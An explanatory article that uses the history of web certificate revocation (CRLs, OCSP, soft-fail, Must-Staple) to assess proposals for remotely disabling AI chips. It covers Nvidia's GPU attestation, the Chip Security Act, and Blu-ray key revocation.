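# What certificate revocation failures teach about remotely disabling AI hardware

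## What is remote disabling, and how does it resemble revoking a certificate?

Remote disabling means making hardware stop working, or making it useless, from a distance after someone has bought it. For AI chips (processors built or sold for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs), it is so far mostly a proposal. Researchers have suggested using it to enforce export controls and to halt the training of a dangerous model.

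The internet has dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates. The secret keys behind these certificates sometimes leak, and the organisations that issued the certificates then have to cancel them early. This is called revocation, and it has often gone badly. Its failures are a fair guide to the problems a chip-disabling system would face, because in both cases a central body withdraws an approval and machines all over the world have to act on the change.

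### One website, one stolen key

A bank's web server, for example, holds a key pair, which is two large numbers generated together. The server keeps the private key secret, and anyone can have the public key. The server uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, s = Sign(private key, message), which is a number that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature by computing Verify(public key, message, s). The result is true only if the matching private key produced s for exactly that message, so the check fails if even one letter changes. If the signature scheme is sound, nobody can produce a valid s without the private key.

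A visitor cannot tell from a public key alone whose it is. So the bank goes to a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signature on a certificate other software accepts. The CA checks that the bank controls its web address and issues a certificate, a short signed file containing the address, the bank's public key, a serial number, and start and expiry dates. The CA usually signs the certificate with an intermediate key, which its root key has signed. The root key is at the top of this chain, so no higher key can cancel it. Browser makers ship their browsers with a list of CAs' root keys, so a browser can check the bank's certificate without having dealt with the CA before.

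When a customer connects, the browser checks the CA's signature, the dates and the address on the certificate. It also makes the server sign fresh data from that connection, which only a holder of the private key can do.

Now suppose a thief copies the bank's private key. The certificate is public, so he has that too. If he can also direct a customer's traffic to his own server, for instance by running the wifi in a café, his server passes every check. When the bank discovers the theft, it generates a new key pair and gets a new certificate, but the old certificate still has a valid signature and months left before it expires. The CA cannot change existing copies of it.

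The CA can publish the cancellation separately in two standard ways. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed list of the serial numbers of cancelled certificates, which the browser downloads and searches. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) instead lets the browser query the CA about one serial number and get back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Both work only if the CA's message reaches the browser. The thief who controls the café's wifi can block the query, and browsers have commonly accepted the certificate anyway when they got no answer, which is called soft-fail.

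Alternatively, the CA can avoid the message altogether by issuing certificates that last only a few days. The bank then has to renew constantly, and the CA can cancel a certificate by declining to renew it. The thief can use the stolen certificate only until it expires.

### Three ways to disable a chip

Each of these practices has a counterpart in hardware. The most obvious is a stop command. The chip's designers store the disabling authority's public key in the chip, and the chip shuts down when it receives an order with a valid signature. The order might be a list of serial numbers that every chip downloads, like a CRL, or the answer to a query that the chip sends regularly, as in OCSP. Each query should contain a nonce, a random number used only once, or the owner could record an old "good" answer and keep replaying it.

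An expiring licence reverses this. The chip needs a signed permission to run, and stops or slows when its allowance runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this offline licensing and describes chips with cryptographic circuits that perform operations only under a licence. The allowance can be an amount of computation instead of a length of time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a design by James Petrie in which thousands of small blocks spread across the chip check the licence and count down such an allowance.

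The last way leaves the chip running but stops others from trusting it. Recent data-centre GPUs can produce an attestation, a signed report of the chip's identity and firmware (built-in control software). A cloud customer can ask for one before sending confidential data to a machine. The customer can trust the signature because the chipmaker has certified the chip's key, much as a CA certifies a bank's. If the chipmaker revokes that certificate, customers who check its status will refuse to use the chip.

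| Way of disabling | What the authority does | Web practice it resembles | If no message gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Sends a signed order to shut down, or lists the chip as cancelled | CRL or OCSP | The chip runs on, unless its designers made it stop |
| Expiring licence | Declines to renew a signed permission | Short-lived certificate | The chip stops or slows when its allowance runs out |
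| Refusing to vouch | Revokes the certificate behind the chip's identity | Revoking a device certificate | Outsiders may go on accepting the chip |

The analogy is weakest on who does the checking. On the web, the customer's browser checks the bank's certificate, and the customer wants to know about the thief. With a stop command or a licence, the chip checks itself, in a building that belongs to the person the check is aimed at. He can unplug the network cable or try to replace the firmware, and with enough time and a laboratory he can open the package and attack the circuits. Refusing to vouch is closer to the web, because an outsider does the checking for his own protection. But an owner who needs no outsider's approval, such as somebody with a smuggled cluster, his own data and his own model, can ignore the refusal.

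### Who would hold the power, and for what

The disabling authority is whoever can send stop commands or grant and refuse licences. Ansari sorts hardware controls by four settings: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, treaties among many states, and industry self-regulation. In practice, the authority in these settings is a chipmaker, a national regulator, or a group of states acting together.

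Preventing smuggling is the purpose closest to current policy. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if chips could reliably report their location, an authority could deactivate those that turn up in countries under export controls, and the US would have less reason to extend the controls to third countries that smugglers route chips through. They add that governments would need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before rolling back any controls. Theft is a simpler case because the rightful owner would ask for the chip to be disabled. Chipmakers also have a commercial motive. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and wired them together for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Hardware controls could let a company enforce such terms, though buyers might reasonably find this use less appealing than preventing smuggling.

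A regulator or a group of states may also want to stop a particular developer's dangerous training run. Ansari summarises one proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, which would combine caps on computation with offline licensing and chip registries.

These purposes make very different demands. A stolen or smuggled chip is one serial number among millions, and a delay of some weeks before it stops is only a nuisance. A frontier training run may use more than 100,000 chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues. The authority would have to stop most of them together, possibly within hours, while their owner's lawyers and engineers worked against it. A mechanism that is good enough for stolen or smuggled chips could therefore be useless for stopping a training run.

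Building remote disabling into chips would also take years. Ansari rates controls built into the chip among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms in his survey. He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these controls, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had them. If work began now, the controls would be widespread around 2032 to 2034. Browser makers, by comparison, can send a new revocation check to most of their users in weeks.

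### Where policy stands in December 2026

Revocation starts with someone noticing the theft, and US chip policy is still at that stage. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether an exported AI chip has been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department up to a year after enactment and does not prescribe a method. The options include software, firmware, hardware, physical security and periodic on-site audits. Company attestations and location pings would also be allowed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

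A location ping times a signal to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it. He could, however, extract the chip's private key and answer from a server in the right city, which is the same problem the bank has. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page in support of the bill, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Either accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to identify a building.

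The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's own engineers may be less doubtful. According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that company representatives had assured him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking.

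The Act does not require disabling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The fund takes this to mean that the Act forbids kill switches, but the quoted words don't support that. They prevent the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but they don't prohibit a chipmaker from choosing to build one.

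The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. In July 2026 it was due to go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the defence package (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a draft dated 8 December, still had a blank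 for the bill number, so the final votes were yet to come. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 concerns the models that developers run, not chips.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs, known as neoclouds, will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a 2025 tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the Commerce Department uses its records in audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026). Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server telemetry and signal delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

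A hundred thousand GPUs is only roughly the hardware for one frontier training run, and it is fewer than the 140,000 chips that smugglers took to China in 2024 alone, according to an estimate that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites. Fleet Intelligence also reports only on chips whose holders run it. The useful sign of smuggling is that a chip Nvidia shipped to Malaysia, for example, has stopped reporting, but a broken chip or a strict firewall would look the same. Fleet Intelligence is also only a means of reporting, and Nvidia has said since August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

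### Two tests

Any disabling mechanism must be reliable and resist abuse and hijacking. It is reliable if it stops the chips it should and leaves the others running. It resists abuse and hijacking if it prevents anyone from stopping or freeing chips when they should not. That includes an intruder who has obtained the authority's signing key, and the authority itself if it uses its lawful power for a purpose nobody agreed to.

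The bank's CRL does poorly on the first test, because the thief controls the café's wifi, and fairly well on the second. A stranger cannot cancel the bank's certificate because he cannot forge the CA's signature. Even a CA that cancelled it out of spite would do limited harm, since the bank could get a new one from a competing CA. The owner of a chip with one authority's public key fixed in its circuits could not switch to another authority.

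Designers also cannot work on the two tests separately. If they deal with blocked messages by making every chip stop when it receives nothing from the authority, a smuggler can no longer keep a chip running by unplugging the cable. But anyone who can keep the authority's servers offline for long enough can then stop every lawful chip as well, without forging a signature.

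## Why did browsers ignore failed revocation checks, and would a stop command do better?

Browser makers decided that a page should load even if the certificate authority did not answer a revocation check, so an attacker could defeat the check by blocking it. The holder of a smuggled AI chip could block a stop command in the same way, and would have far more control over the chip's connection than an attacker on a café's Wi-Fi has over a browser's.

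### When the CA does not answer

When a customer opens the bank's website in a browser that uses OCSP, the browser sends a query, usually unencrypted, to an address given in the bank's certificate. It delays loading the page while it waits for the CA's answer.

Sometimes the browser gets no usable answer, for example because the query times out or the CA's server returns an error. A browser that soft-fails then loads the page as if the answer had been "good", usually without telling the customer, while one that hard-fails refuses to load it.

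Hard-fail is safer against the thief, but it makes every website depend on its CA's servers. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, gave an example in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), on his blog ImperialViolet. If the CA Verisign corrupted its revocation database and needed six hours to rebuild it, large parts of the encrypted web would be down until then. He thought websites might then hesitate to use encryption at all. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an overview from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, adds that hard-fail would make OCSP servers a target, because an attacker who flooded one with traffic could make thousands of websites unreachable.

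Small failures were common too. According to a comment on Mozilla's bug tracker, about 10% of OCSP checks fail because of network errors. Under hard-fail, each of those errors would have stopped a page from loading. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, point out that the user would see her browser fail to open a page that a less careful browser opens. The first browser maker to switch to hard-fail would have been blamed for failures of other companies' servers, and would probably have lost users.

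OCSP became a standard in 1999, but Internet Explorer turned it on by default only in 2006 and Firefox in 2008 (Ristić, *The Slow Death of OCSP*, 2025). CAs saw little traffic in the meantime and spent little on the service, which is partly why it was slow and unreliable when browsers began using it. Browser makers responded by ignoring network failures. In April 2014, Langley wrote on ImperialViolet that "everyone does soft-fail".

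Liu and colleagues thought soft-fail was the wrong choice. They argued that hard-fail would tell users about a real risk and press CAs to run better servers. An OCSP answer is a small signed file, so content delivery networks, which keep copies of files close to users, could handle most of the requests. These networks did make checks faster. *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, Lok and colleagues, 2018) cites studies that put the median check at 291 milliseconds in 2012 and 20 milliseconds in 2016, when such networks handled 94% of the queries. Hard-fail would have been less disruptive by then, but the major browsers kept soft-fail.

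### Langley's test

In March 2011 Langley tested what browsers did when revocation checks failed. He wrote a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the internet. It let encrypted connections to websites through and answered every other request, including the checks, with an error code.

Internet Explorer 8 and Safari loaded the page with no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 gave no warning, although a reader noticed that it had dropped the special marking for sites whose owners a CA had vetted more thoroughly. Chrome 12 on Windows showed a small icon, but it used the same icon for pages with some unencrypted content, and Langley suspected that many people would ignore it. Chrome also refused to load sites that required browsers to use encryption, but Langley later removed that behaviour.

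This informal test covered only a few browsers, but even a very crude proxy attack worked.

Langley then considered the attacker's location. An attacker close to the bank's server can intercept every customer's connection to the bank, but the customers' queries to the CA take other routes, so they still get the answer "revoked". An attacker close to one customer, as in the café, can attack fewer people, but all their traffic passes through him, so he can block the query as well. Langley's examples of the second case were open wifi networks and attacks in Tunisia.

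A year later, in the mailing-list post *State of SSL-brokenness*, Langley (2012) was more pessimistic about revocation even against an attacker near the server. CAs commonly test whether an applicant controls a web address by contacting the server at that address. Langley pointed out that an attacker who receives the server's traffic can probably pass this test and get new certificates, in which case revoking the stolen one achieves little.

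A check can therefore have a good average record and still be useless. Langley, in a post on ImperialViolet (2012), compared such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". If 99% of queries get an answer, that figure mostly describes customers whom nobody is attacking. The more important figure is the share answered when a thief is present, and the thief can reduce that to zero.

GRC, a software company, objected that a browser may download a CRL while nobody is attacking it and still have the list when the customer walks into the café. Langley took up this objection in another ImperialViolet (2014) post. Browsers do keep CRLs this way, but a stored list protects the customer only if the browser already had a reason to fetch that particular list and the CA had revoked the certificate by then. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 95% of CRLs expire within 24 hours, so the protection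 seldom lasts more than a day. Stored OCSP answers can also do harm, because a "good" answer saved just before the revocation may stay valid for a week.

### How many certificates, and how many checks

Langley's test did not show how much revocation mattered in practice, and soft-fail would be only a theoretical problem if owners hardly ever revoked certificates. Liu and colleagues used 74 scans of the whole IPv4 internet (the older of the internet's two address systems), made between October 2013 and March 2015, and found about 5.1 million website certificates that had been valid at some point. For six months they downloaded 2,800 CRLs every day to see which of these certificates the CAs had revoked.

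More than 8% of the unexpired certificates had been revoked. Most of these revocations followed Heartbleed, a software bug made public in April 2014 that let attackers read private keys from a server's memory, but the share was above 1% even before then. Just over 0.6% of the certificates that servers were still presenting to visitors had been revoked. In these cases, somebody had revoked a certificate but left it on at least one machine, presumably without noticing, because few visitors' browsers showed a warning.

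The same researchers tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. They created a root key, installed it in each browser, and generated new certificates for 244 test cases. In some cases they had revoked one certificate in the chain, and in others the revocation server did not exist, returned an error or did not respond.

By default, no browser both checked every certificate and refused to load the page when a check got no answer. Internet Explorer 11 came closest, since it rejected a site whose own certificate it could not check. Firefox ignored certificate revocation lists (CRLs). None of the mobile browsers checked for revocation, which the researchers attributed to a wish to save bandwidth. The CRL for a typical certificate was 51 kilobytes, and the largest was 76 megabytes.

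Liu and colleagues describe a deadlock behind these numbers. Website administrators argued that they need not revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers argued that they need not check because administrators rarely revoked certificates.

### Stapling and Must-Staple

Engineers got around the blocked query by having the website deliver the CA's answer. In this method, called stapling, the bank's server fetches a signed "good" answer from the CA every few days and attaches it to the certificate whenever a customer connects. The browser checks the CA's signature and the date on the answer, so the bank cannot fake it. The customer doesn't have to wait for a third party, and the CA no longer learns who is visiting the bank.

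Stapling alone does not stop the thief, because his server can leave out the staple and the browser will take it for one of the many servers that don't staple. Under Must-Staple, a standard from October 2015, the CA adds an instruction to the certificate requiring browsers to reject it unless a fresh signed answer comes with it. The thief cannot remove the instruction without invalidating the CA's signature. After the CA revokes the certificate, he can use the last "good" answer until it expires, and then browsers must reject the certificate. At the CAs that Ristić surveyed in January 2025, answers were valid for about seven days.

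It also works during outages. If the CA's server goes down for six hours, the bank's server keeps using an answer that is still valid for days. In theory this is the web's best compromise between soft-fail and hard-fail, but hardly anyone used it. Chung and colleagues looked at 112.8 million valid certificates in April 2018 and found the instruction in 29,709 of them, about 0.02%. They found it in only 100 certificates for the million most popular websites.

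They then tested every party that Must-Staple depends on. To test the CAs, they queried 536 OCSP servers every hour from April to September 2018, from Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul. They found that 36.8% of the servers had at least one outage visible from at least one of these places. On 25 April, servers belonging to the CA Comodo failed for two hours, and clients in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul couldn't get OCSP responses for about 163,000 of the million most popular websites. The server for a certificate used by the bank Wells Fargo returned errors to queries from São Paulo until the end of August.

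Browsers that made live queries and hard-failed would have turned many of these faults into unreachable websites. With Must-Staple, most of the outages would not have mattered, because they typically lasted a few hours and the median answer was valid for a week. Chung and colleagues concluded that the CAs' servers were not the main obstacle.

Browsers and web servers both handled Must-Staple badly. All the browsers asked for a staple, but only Firefox on desktop computers and Android rejected a Must-Staple certificate that arrived without one. Apache and Nginx, two of the most widely used web server programs, did not fetch answers in advance. Nginx sent its first visitor no staple, so Firefox would refuse the connection. Apache kept using answers after they had expired. It also threw away a valid answer when it could not reach the CA, so a short outage could take a Must-Staple website offline.

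Chrome's developers gave similar reasons for not supporting Must-Staple. In *Feature request*, a discussion on their mailing list, one of them wrote that it was not on the roadmap because experience and user metrics showed it was not ready. A user asked in reply whether those metrics were public. Ristić also suspects that poor stapling in Apache and Nginx discouraged browser makers. Administrators had little reason to ask for a feature that only Firefox enforced, and with almost no demand for it, other browser makers had little reason to risk breaking websites by enforcing it.

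### What browsers do in 2026

Most browsers no longer make live checks. Chrome dropped them in 2012, and its open-source project, Chromium, says the browser generally makes neither OCSP nor CRL queries. Google instead sends Chrome a short list of revocations, mainly for emergencies, and Microsoft Edge uses the same list. An administrator can turn live checks back on in either browser, but they are soft-fail, according to text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022).

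Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in public logs and updates it every 12 hours. Mozilla turned off OCSP for ordinary certificates in version 142, in August 2025, according to its *CRLite* (2025). APNIC's April 2026 overview still lists Firefox among the browsers that make OCSP queries, but Mozilla's own account is the better source.

APNIC lists Safari as making these queries too, but that may not help much now that Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, has stopped answering them. A developer reported on Apple's forum, in *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*, that Safari loaded a test site with a revoked Let's Encrypt certificate, while Chrome and Firefox usually blocked it. This is one person's observation, but it is consistent with a soft-failing browser that can't get an answer to its query.

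A revocation list that arrives in advance makes the thief's job harder. He would have to block the customer's updates from the moment of the revocation until she connects at the café, but he controls her connection for perhaps an hour.

### Why a stop command is easier to block

The customer in the café wants the check to work because she would lose money if it failed, and she would probably install a better browser if she understood the problem. But the holder of a diverted chip would lose the use of the chip if the stop command worked. He also controls the chip's connection while he has it, so sending the command in advance doesn't help here, although it does with browsers.

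The holder of the hardware can easily block a stop command. A data-centre GPU normally receives everything through its server, and the server receives everything through the holder's own network equipment. A training run can use data that is already on site, so the holder can disconnect the whole cluster. If he wants to sell access to a model over the internet, he can use ordinary computers to pass only customers' questions to the cluster. A radio receiver in the chip would not solve this, because he could put the machines in a metal enclosure that blocks the signal.

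Designers of off-switches for AI chips have also concluded that a stop command would be unreliable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) states that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip into a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules on its use. It states that even with this protection, the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires, because the owner could block any "stop" signal.

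Petrie contributed to both papers, so they aren't independent, and neither reports an experiment. But the argument assumes only that the holder controls what reaches the chip. Langley used a proxy to show that a much weaker attacker could defeat the same kind of message.

Soft-fail may also have done little harm on the web because few attackers used stolen keys and certificates. Ristić remarks that one doesn't really hear about such attacks. Chip smuggling, by contrast, is an established business, and once the first stop command worked, every serious smuggler would learn to block them.

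The designers could make the order harder to avoid by having the chipmaker put it into software updates that the holder wants for other reasons, or by having a chip that has received it pass it on to its neighbours in the cluster. A careful holder would skip the updates and isolate the whole cluster, but the order might eventually reach a careless one. If the chip permanently disables itself on receiving the order, one accidental connection is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a smuggled cluster has a 2% chance each month of being connected by mistake. The chance that it stays isolated for three years is 0.98³⁶, or about 48%, so the order would reach roughly half of such clusters in that time.

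That would be worthwhile against smuggling but far too slow to stop a dangerous training run. A careful holder can block the order for as long as the hardware lasts, so the exposure window (the longest time a chip can run after the authority decides to disable it) has no upper limit here.

The obvious remedy is hard-fail, in which the chip would query the authority every day, say, and stop if no signed answer came back. The authority could then stop the chip simply by not answering, so it would no longer need a stop command. This is effectively an expiring licence, and Must-Staple worked on the same principle. It also brings back the outages that browser makers feared.

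A soft-failing stop command doesn't have that problem, because every lawful chip would keep working even if the authority were offline for a month. An owner who heard that an intruder had stolen the authority's signing key could also disconnect his cluster before a false order arrived. So stop commands are unreliable because they are easy to block, but this also gives lawful owners some protection against abuse.

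### Where a stop command would still work

Langley's attacker near the server could not block the revocation check because he did not control the customers' route to the certificate authority. Likewise, a stop command works only if whoever controls the route to the chip wants the command to get through, or at least has no reason to block it.

| Case | Who controls the chip's network | Would that party block the order? | Likely result |
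|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud customer misuses rented chips | The cloud company | Usually not | The chips stop |
| An unsuspecting buyer has stolen chips | The buyer | No, he doesn't know about it | The chips stop once they are online |
| A smuggler runs his own cluster | The smuggler | Yes | The chips run on unless he makes a mistake |
| A regulator wants to stop a company's own training run | The company | Perhaps, if it is willing to break the law | Depends on the company |

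The cloud customer is the easiest case because he rents the chips by the hour, never sees the building, and cannot reconfigure the network outside his rented machines. Ristić thinks OCSP could still be robust, even with hard-fail and live answers, in private systems where one party controls both ends of the connection. A cloud company's data centre is such a system. If the authority's servers failed, the company could phone the authority, and if the network failed, the company's staff would repair it.

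But the cloud company hardly needs a stop command. It can end the customer's session or cut the power to the racks, and Petrie himself calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern them. A command built into the chip would mainly help someone outside the company, such as a regulator. The regulator could require each chip to return a signed acknowledgement with a fresh nonce before shutting down, which would provide some evidence besides the company's word that the order had arrived. If 400 of 10,000 chips sent nothing back, inspectors would know which ones to look for.

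A stop command would work better on stolen chips. The owner can supply the serial numbers, and a buyer who doesn't know the chips were stolen may connect them to the internet as usual. The command would also lower the price of stolen chips, since a buyer who knew about it would have to keep them offline or risk having them disabled.

Cloud companies outside the US fall between these cases. A company that depends on Nvidia for software support and its next delivery has a good reason to keep its chips connected and obey an order covering a few hundred of them. If the order covered its whole business, it would no longer have that reason and could disconnect the chips the same day.

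If a regulator orders a developer to abandon a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a letter is enough as long as the developer accepts the law. Otherwise, the developer's engineers can block the stop command at the firewall, and the regulator will have to send people to the building to turn off the power.

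## What has revocation achieved in hardware so far?

Nvidia already issues certificates to its data-centre GPUs and can revoke them. A GPU with a revoked certificate fails attestation but can still compute. The companies behind Blu-ray, PCs and Android phones have been revoking hardware keys and software for longer. Their revocations spread best when they came with something the owner wanted, such as a new film, but people still found new keys.

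### How a customer checks a GPU

Suppose the bank rents an Nvidia H100 to train a fraud detector on its customers' payments, and doesn't want the cloud company's staff to read the data. It can use confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts the rented machine's memory and the GPU blocks outside access to most of its own memory. All data sent between the two is encrypted.

Before sending any payments, the bank needs to check that the GPU is genuine and runs unaltered firmware. Nvidia publishes few details of how this check works, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces the process together from patents, talks, documentation and experiments with the open part of Nvidia's driver.

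During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The GPU uses this identity key to certify a separate attestation key, with which it signs its reports. A program called the verifier, running inside the bank's rented machine, collects a chain of five certificates:

1. Nvidia's root certificate
2. a certificate for the GPU model
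3. a certificate for the provisioner, the Nvidia authority that certifies individual GPUs
4. the GPU's own identity certificate
5. the certificate for its attestation key

The last two certificates in the chain come from the GPU and the others from the driver. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier replaces the root with its own copy. It then checks the signatures and queries Nvidia's OCSP service about the certificates.

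If the checks pass, the verifier obtains the GPU's signed report. The report includes a nonce (a number used only once), so the cloud company cannot submit an old report from before somebody altered the firmware. It also contains 64 records, each with a hash (a digital fingerprint) of a piece of firmware or a setting. Nvidia publishes signed reference files with the correct hashes for each driver and firmware version, and the verifier compares these with the hashes in the report.

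The verifier also checks whether Nvidia has revoked the reference files' certificates. Nvidia can therefore withdraw approval from a faulty firmware version without revoking any chips. The owner can resolve the problem by installing another version, but cannot replace an identity key in the silicon.

At the end, the bank gets an overall verdict of true or false. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the details, which include the certificates' status, the reason for any revocation, and whether the nonce in the OCSP response matched the one in the request.

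### What Nvidia's revocation service does

Nvidia opened its OCSP service for the H100 on 29 July 2023 and extended it to NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs within a server, in August 2024, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. The service can give the same three answers as OCSP on the web. The sample answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, from September 2024, is valid for exactly one day, compared with about a week for the website CAs in Ristić's survey. The certificate in the sample seems to belong to a firmware reference file, so the period for GPUs may differ. OCSP checks one serial number at a time, so outsiders cannot easily find out how many GPU certificates Nvidia has revoked, if any.

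A nonce prevents replays. The protocol makes it optional, but Nvidia's older verification tool sends one unless the user turns this off, according to Nvidia's *Usage*.

Nvidia also chose hard-fail, whereas browsers chose soft-fail. According to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the verification tools abort and return an error if a network error persists after retries. Hard-fail is easier to tolerate here than in a browser because the bank runs the check before starting a job that may last for days. If Nvidia's server is down, the bank can try again later, whereas a person opening a web page won't wait even ten seconds.

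At sites without internet access, a verifier gets no OCSP answer and rejects even a good GPU. For these customers Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of the reference files and OCSP data on the premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that access to Trust Outpost requires an agreement with the company. A revocation presumably takes effect at such a site only once someone has updated the copies, which means a longer delay than at a connected site.

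Another company's verifier still depends on Nvidia. Intel offers a service that can check Nvidia GPUs locally, but it gets the reference files and revocation status from Nvidia.

Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, a status the certificate standards provide for suspensions that may be temporary. By default a hold makes attestation fail, as any other revocation does, but Nvidia's *Introduction* to its newer command-line tool describes an option to continue anyway. The older tool offered this option only for the certificates of reference files, and Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the hold status for firmware reference files. So Nvidia may use holds mainly to discourage old firmware. But a hold would also suit a chip that an authority suspects was smuggled, because the authority could lift the hold if it found that the owner had moved the chip lawfully.

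### A revoked chip still computes

When a GPU's certificate chain contains a revoked certificate, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python tools only advises the user to stop using the device or software and "obtain a replacement". The OCSP response reporting the revocation goes to the verifier, a program on the customer's machine. Nvidia describes no step in which the GPU receives or reacts to that response, and no effect of revocation on the chip's ability to compute. In December 2025 Nvidia again denied that its GPUs have kill switches.

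Confidential mode has something closer to an off-switch, because a GPU in this mode accepts no work until someone marks it as ready. Nvidia explains that passing attestation doesn't do this automatically, so the user or the data centre's management software has to. The older verifier can set the state based on its result, but only if the user runs it with administrator rights, as Nvidia notes in its installation instructions. If someone sets the state back to "not ready" after attestation, the driver fails to load until the virtual machine restarts, according to Nvidia's operations guide (2025).

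A cloud company could therefore set up its machines so that a revoked GPU never gets confidential work. But whoever administers the machine decides whether to mark the GPU as ready, and Nvidia does not describe any check by the GPU that the verdict was favourable first. Outside confidential mode, the GPU doesn't need to be marked as ready at all, so a smuggler could leave that mode off.

Some lawful GPUs have failed attestation while working normally. Nvidia can repair certain H100-generation chips by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. But the repair changes the hashes in the chip's attestation report, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the new values. Nvidia had to tell customers that a failed check on such a chip might result from the repair rather than an attack. If failing attestation had automatically disabled a chip, some of these repaired chips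 would have been shut down.

Revocation thus matters only where someone requires attestation. Nvidia suggests using attestation when training on personal data, answering queries that contain company secrets, and protecting valuable models. The last use could affect smugglers, because a developer that lets other companies run its model on their own hardware could send the decryption key only to GPUs that pass attestation. A revoked chip could not then run that model, though it could still run any model whose weights are freely available.

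A smuggler who rents out his chips would also lose customers like the bank. He would keep customers who want cheap computing and don't ask where it comes from, but nobody knows how many of them there are.

Large training runs are harder to reach this way. As of November 2025, Nvidia's confidential mode did not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards move data directly to and from a GPU's memory. Developers use this feature to make thousands of GPUs work together quickly, so they had a good reason to train outside confidential mode. They can still attest GPUs outside that mode, but they would be checking their own chips and would have no reason to act on an unwelcome result.

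Nvidia itself could insist that chips pass attestation. Its new requirement that neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence would make chips report to the company regularly, and Nvidia could refuse support or further deliveries to a cloud company whose chips failed. So far, according to Nvidia, the tool monitors the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

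### Blu-ray discs that carried their own revocations

The film industry found a way to deliver revocations that owners could hardly block. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) has protected films on high-definition discs since 2006. Every licensed player holds a set of secret device keys, and every disc has a media key block, a table of encrypted values that the player uses with its device keys to work out the key to the film. To revoke a player, the licensing body, AACS LA, changes the table on new discs so that the player can no longer work out the key.

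The player needs no internet connection, and its owner can't remove the table without losing the film. He can still watch his old discs, but each new one will play only if his player still has permission.

AACS LA had to use this system within a year. In February 2007 a hacker who called himself arnezami published a key that unlocked all the discs released until then. People had been extracting keys from software players on PCs, which had to hold them in ordinary computer memory. In April AACS LA announced that it would expire the keys of the affected programs. Corel, which made one of them, WinDVD, warned users that they could not play high-definition discs unless they installed an update.

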